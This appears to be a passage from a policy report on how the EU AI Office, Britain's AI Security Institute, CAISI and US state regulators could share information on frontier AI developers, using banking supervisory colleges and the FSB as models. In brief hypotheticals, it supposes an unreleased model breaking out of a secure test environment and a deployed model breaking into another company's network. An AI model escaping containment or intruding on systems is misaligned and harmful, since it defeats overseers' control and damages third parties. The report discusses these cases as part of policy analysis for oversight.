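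The words "regulatory authorities" may cause more trouble. The AI Office's closest foreign partners are institutes that test models but do not regulate. A provider could argue that the Commission may not share the provider's secrets with such an institute, even under a signed arrangement. The Commission could perhaps avoid this by signing with a government department that has regulatory powers, but the department would then have to control how the institute used the information.

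The arrangements that the Commission has announced are mostly about science and policy:

- In April 2024 the EU and the United States agreed on a dialogue between the AI Office and the institute that is now the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It was to cover scientific information such as benchmarks and possible risks.
- In November 2024 the Commission and Singapore signed an administrative arrangement on AI safety, which includes joint testing and research.
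- In December 2025 Canada and the EU signed two agreements at the time of a G7 ministers' meeting in Montreal, according to *Canada turns to EU for agreements on AI*.

The public descriptions of these arrangements do not mention exchanging companies' confidential documents. The AI Office also cooperates with Britain's AI Security Institute through the international network, but the two do not appear to have signed their own memorandum.

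Without an Article 78 arrangement, the Office can still share its own test methods and anything a company has published. It could probably share a confidential document if the company agreed, since the secrecy rules exist largely to protect the company. If OpenAI objected, however, the Office could not safely share OpenAI's written replies to the Commission's questions with Britain.

### The representative in the EU

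The AI Act partly makes up for the AI Office's distance from providers outside the EU by requiring them to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before they put a general-purpose model on the market there. Under Article 54, the representative checks that the provider has prepared the required documents, keeps copies for ten years and supplies them to the AI Office on request. Providers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk.

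The representative also has a duty like a whistleblower's. If it considers that the provider is breaking the AI Act, it must end its mandate and immediately tell the AI Office why. The provider would then need a new representative, and the Office would know which suspected breach to investigate. But the provider chooses and pays the representative, which may see only what the provider sends.

### Testing institutes without powers

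Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Department of Commerce's CAISI have staff who can test the most advanced models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks. Both bodies mostly depend on agreements with developers for access to models. In August 2024, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give CAISI's predecessor access to new models before and after release.

If British testers found that an unreleased model could break out of a secure test environment, they could warn the developer and their own ministers, but could not order the developer to delay the release. *Guardrails for growth*, a November 2026 report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, describes this weakness. It identifies ten gaps in British rules, including the lack of mandatory incident reporting and of legal powers to demand access to models or stop a dangerous system. The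 British government has been reluctant to legislate. AI minister Kanishka Narayan said in September that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*, 2026).

Nine countries and the EU founded the international network of institutes in November 2024. Its members run joint exercises in which they give the same model the same tasks, sometimes in several languages, and compare the results. This helps them tell whether a difference in results comes from the model or from how an institute ran the test. The AI Office needs this kind of work before it can defend an evaluation in court. But the network cannot require a developer to supply a model or correct a fault.

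An institute with no powers over developers can find it easier to get information from them, because they may be more willing to show an unfinished model to testers who cannot fine them than to an authority that can. Any plan to connect the institutes with the AI Office has to preserve some of that openness.

### Does an American developer have a home supervisor?

On the American side, the Federal Reserve supervises the whole JPMorgan group, including its operations in Frankfurt. The Fed can examine the parent company, order changes and restrict its business, under rules based partly on the same Basel standards as the EU's. No American authority has all of these powers over OpenAI, Anthropic or Google as developers of general-purpose models.

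California comes closest among the authorities whose laws already apply. Since January 2026, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers normally have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. The law doesn't create regular inspections or let any authority order a developer to withdraw a model.

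New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. It sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and creates an office for AI developers inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks. That office could become a natural partner for the AI Office because the department has long exchanged confidential information with foreign supervisors.

| | Federal Reserve: a large bank | California: an AI developer | New York from 2027: an AI developer | CAISI: an AI developer |
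|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Regular reports and anything it asks for | Published safety plans, incident reports | Published safety plans, incident reports | What the developer agrees to provide |
| Inspection | Yes | No | No regular inspections | Tests by agreement |
| Order to change or stop | Yes | No general power | No general power | No |
| Fines | Yes | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, $3 million for repeat violations | No |

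California's statute lets officials pass incident reports to the federal government and to other state bodies, but does not mention foreign authorities. Congress could also override state AI rules, so an arrangement between the EU and California might not last.

The US federal government has preferred voluntary commitments. Wheeler (2026) argues in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that President Trump's accord lets the companies decide how far their own oversight should go. A company could therefore keep its promise while showing outsiders very little.

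The industry may create a stronger body itself. AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) attributes the idea to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The body would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that examines American brokers and can fine or expel them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* said in July 2026 that the industry and the administration could soon agree on such a body, and that its effectiveness would depend on how it was designed.

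The most important choice is whether membership will be compulsory. FINRA has power over brokers because federal law requires most of them to join and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA. If an AI body without that legal support expelled a developer, the developer would carry on selling its models. The European Commission would also have to decide whether a private organisation could count as a "regulatory authority" under Article 78.

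### How the Financial Stability Board works without binding powers

Several proposals for international cooperation on AI borrow from the Financial Stability Board (FSB). The G20 set it up in 2009 to make the financial system less likely to fail again. Its members include finance ministries, central banks and supervisors from 24 countries and the EU, as well as bodies such as the International Monetary Fund. Its charter creates no legal rights or obligations, and the FSB has no power over banks.

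The FSB cannot impose capital requirements, but it is influential because national authorities attach legal consequences to its work. Every November it publishes a list of the banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide, and national authorities then use their own laws to make those banks hold extra capital. A listed bank with risk-weighted assets of €500 billion and an extra requirement of 1.5% needs another €7.5 billion. Without the list, each country would have to decide alone which banks were globally important, and would have an incentive to leave out its own.

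The FSB's members also review one another. A team from several countries examines whether a member has done what it agreed to do, and publishes the result. A government that ignores the team's criticism faces no fine, though foreign supervisors may trust its banks less.

*How a Small Swiss City Could Help Regulators* (Bennett, 2026) describes the Basel Committee as a place where supervisors agree on shared expectations so that a bank cannot play them off against one another. Bennett, who used to lead international work on online safety at the British regulator Ofcom, thinks online safety regulators could copy this even if their countries ban different content. They could agree on when a company should assess its risks and what makes an assessment good. AI supervisors could do the same without first agreeing on how much risk is acceptable.

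Countries can agree to voluntary standards and then fail to apply them on time. The Basel Committee's members agreed to apply the last part of their post-crisis capital rules by January 2023, but the EU, Britain and the United States all missed the date because each worried about putting its own banks at a disadvantage. Governments that see AI as a race would probably worry even more about putting their own companies at a disadvantage.

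The FSB already treats AI as a danger to banks. In August its chair, Andrew Bailey, who is also governor of the Bank of England, warned the G20 about the risks of frontier AI, the most advanced models (*FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, 2026). According to Reuters' *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability, watchdog says* (2026), he also warned that G20 countries lacked systems for managing the deployment of such models. The FSB can press bank supervisors to prepare for AI-assisted attacks, but AI developers are outside its mandate.

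### International proposals in 2026

The idea of an FSB for AI came up at the G7 summit in June 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a forum in which countries would set common standards, and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared it to the FSB, as Hemmadi (2026) reports from an account by OpenAI's Chris Lehane. Carney is a former chair of the FSB, so the comparison came from someone who knows its limits. Governments then made several proposals of their own:

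- **Technology Stability Board.** On 22 September Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed this board with G7 counterparts. It would evaluate AI models before their release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). On 3 December Solomon was still urging governments to set it up soon, as Karadeglija (2026), in *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, reports, so it has no members yet.
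- **The Finnish-Norwegian call.** The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on 21 September, asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when models reach certain capabilities. Leaders or ministers from 20 countries and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen signed it at first. Four days later it had the support of 26 countries, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026), but not of the United States or China. The institution does not exist.
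- **The Paris Call.** On 9 November France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed this declaration with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere, as Nichols (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, reports. According to Teige (2026), in *Finland’s AI Safety Push*, the signatories promised to check the strongest models for dangerous abilities and to alert one another to serious incidents. The promises already apply, but nobody can enforce them, and the United States and China have not signed.

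Canada's board would evaluate models before release, whereas the FSB never examines an individual bank. The board would therefore need specialists, secure computers and access to companies' secrets from its first day. A body closer to the FSB could start with less. It could publish a list of the most capable models, which the Commission could use when deciding which of them to place in the systemic-risk class.

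The United States would be the most important member of any such body, but it is the least willing to join. The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) reported that in September the US was rejecting any push to regulate the technology while other countries called for more oversight at the UN. The EU hopes this will change. According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report, Brussels has renewed its effort for a global agreement since the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Von der Leyen expects an agreement to take time, and Congress cannot make a president join an international board.

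Britain will chair the G20 in 2027. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain could use this opportunity to lead on safeguards against losing control of AI, but needs the support of the United States and China. Britain would also be more convincing if its own institute could legally demand access to a model.

### A college for one American developer

A supervisory college might be possible before a global body, because it needs only the few authorities that already deal with the same company. There is a good argument for starting with supervisors rather than legislators, because the United States, China and the EU want different things from AI law and are unlikely to agree on common rules soon. Officials who apply different laws can still share expertise and avoid each asking a company for the same test. British regulators for privacy, competition, communications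 and finance first cooperated at home, then launched a network with their counterparts abroad in 2023.

The argument depends on each country having a supervisor to send to a college. For AI, some members would have powers and others only technical skill. Suppose an American developer sells a systemic-risk model in the EU, Britain, Canada and Japan. The developer's college would need answers to six questions.

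In banking, the home supervisor leads the supervisory college because it sees the whole group. For a US AI developer, the home authority would be CAISI, which cannot demand information. The AI Office has that power but is a host authority. The most workable arrangement would be for CAISI to chair the technical work while the AI Office organises the exchange of documents. If the US government refused to take part, the AI Office could still run a smaller college with Britain, Canada and Japan, but no member would have authority over the developer's headquarters.

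A small core of members could include the AI Office, CAISI, the British institute and the authorities in California and New York. Canada, Japan and other countries where many people use the model could join a wider group that receives the main conclusions. As in banking, a small core makes it easier to share information, but authorities outside it may not trust conclusions they cannot check.

For members to share confidential information, the Commission would need Article 78 arrangements with the foreign authorities, and California might have to change its law. It would be quicker for the developer to consent. Companies planning an international merger often sign waivers that let competition authorities discuss their confidential documents. An AI developer could likewise send its safety report to every core member and permit them to discuss it. The members would not need the model's weights,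 which could stay on the developer's computers.

The authorities could assess a model together, with each examining the subject it knows best. The British institute might test the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, CAISI might test how much it helps with biological weapons, and the AI Office might test whether its safeguards work in all the EU's languages. They would combine the results in a short report that recorded where they agreed and disagreed. An EU bank college has four months to agree on capital, which would be too long here because, if the developer released a new model every three months, the report on each model would arrive after its successor. A preliminary report within four weeks, with a fuller one every year, would be more useful.

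If the AI Office considers a model's safeguards against cyberattacks too weak and CAISI finds them sufficient, a vote would be pointless, because the losing authority could not lawfully give up its own judgement. Each authority should explain its position in writing and then use whatever powers it has. The Commission could require more safeguards or restrict the model in the EU, while the developer could continue to sell it elsewhere. The developer would at least know the reasons for each position, and CAISI would have to answer the AI Office's evidence.

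A developer could report an incident to all core members at once, using the same form. Suppose that in 2027 its model breaks into another company's network, and the developer realises this on a Monday morning. If the incident met each jurisdiction's definition, the developer would have to tell New York by Thursday morning, the AI Office by Saturday under the Code of Practice, and California within 15 days. A common channel could inform all core members by Thursday. It would also reach countries whose laws don't require a report.

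The Commission could not force the developer to accept all of this. But the developer would have a reason to cooperate even if it opposes stricter regulation, because it already answers questions from several governments and one shared report would save its engineers time.

Rosenbacke and colleagues say that banking supervision began as an agreement among the supervised banks and became legally binding only later. An AI college might develop in the same way. The danger is that governments will treat the voluntary college as the final arrangement, especially if the company can leave when a question becomes awkward.

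### Objections to sharing

National security is the most difficult obstacle. A detailed test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon may contain useful instructions, and a cyber test may reveal weaknesses that others could exploit. Intelligence agencies may also want to keep a weakness secret to use it themselves. The institutes could share a conclusion, such as that a model gives an untrained person substantial help, without the prompts and answers behind it. The other authorities would then have to trust the conclusion, and the Commission could hardly base a restriction on evidence it was not allowed to see.

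Governments have overcome suspicion on a more dangerous subject. Rosenbacke and colleagues recall that in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. Inspectors can count missiles and see whether they have been destroyed, but they cannot easily tell whether a company has kept a copy of a model. The precedent therefore gives more reason to expect that governments could agree to inspections of AI companies than that the inspections would work.

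The AI developer might object to a college because the British institute could pass its findings to the AI Office, and the Commission could use them to prepare a fine. The developer might then stop inviting the British testers. A college could forbid members to use shared documents as evidence without the consent of whoever supplied them. Some risk would remain, because an official who had read the findings would know what to request under Article 91. The developer would have more reason to accept that risk if refusing a test could also have legal consequences in Britain or the United States.

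Trade creates another problem that bank supervisors largely avoid. The Commission negotiates tariffs, so American authorities could reasonably worry that their secrets will help the EU in trade talks, and ask for a written promise that only enforcement staff would read their documents. The Federal Reserve need not worry about this with the ECB, which does not negotiate tariffs. To put pressure on the EU, the US government could also tell CAISI to leave a college, and the remaining members would then need another way to hear about incidents.

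A college for a Chinese developer would raise a different difficulty. China's Cyberspace Administration requires security assessments for many AI services before the public can use them, so it has more control over Chinese developers than CAISI has over American ones. But its assessments are also meant to enforce political censorship, and the Commission would find it hard to conclude that European companies' secrets were safe there. Cooperation would probably have to start with warnings about dangerous incidents, which both sides could send without sharing a company's files.
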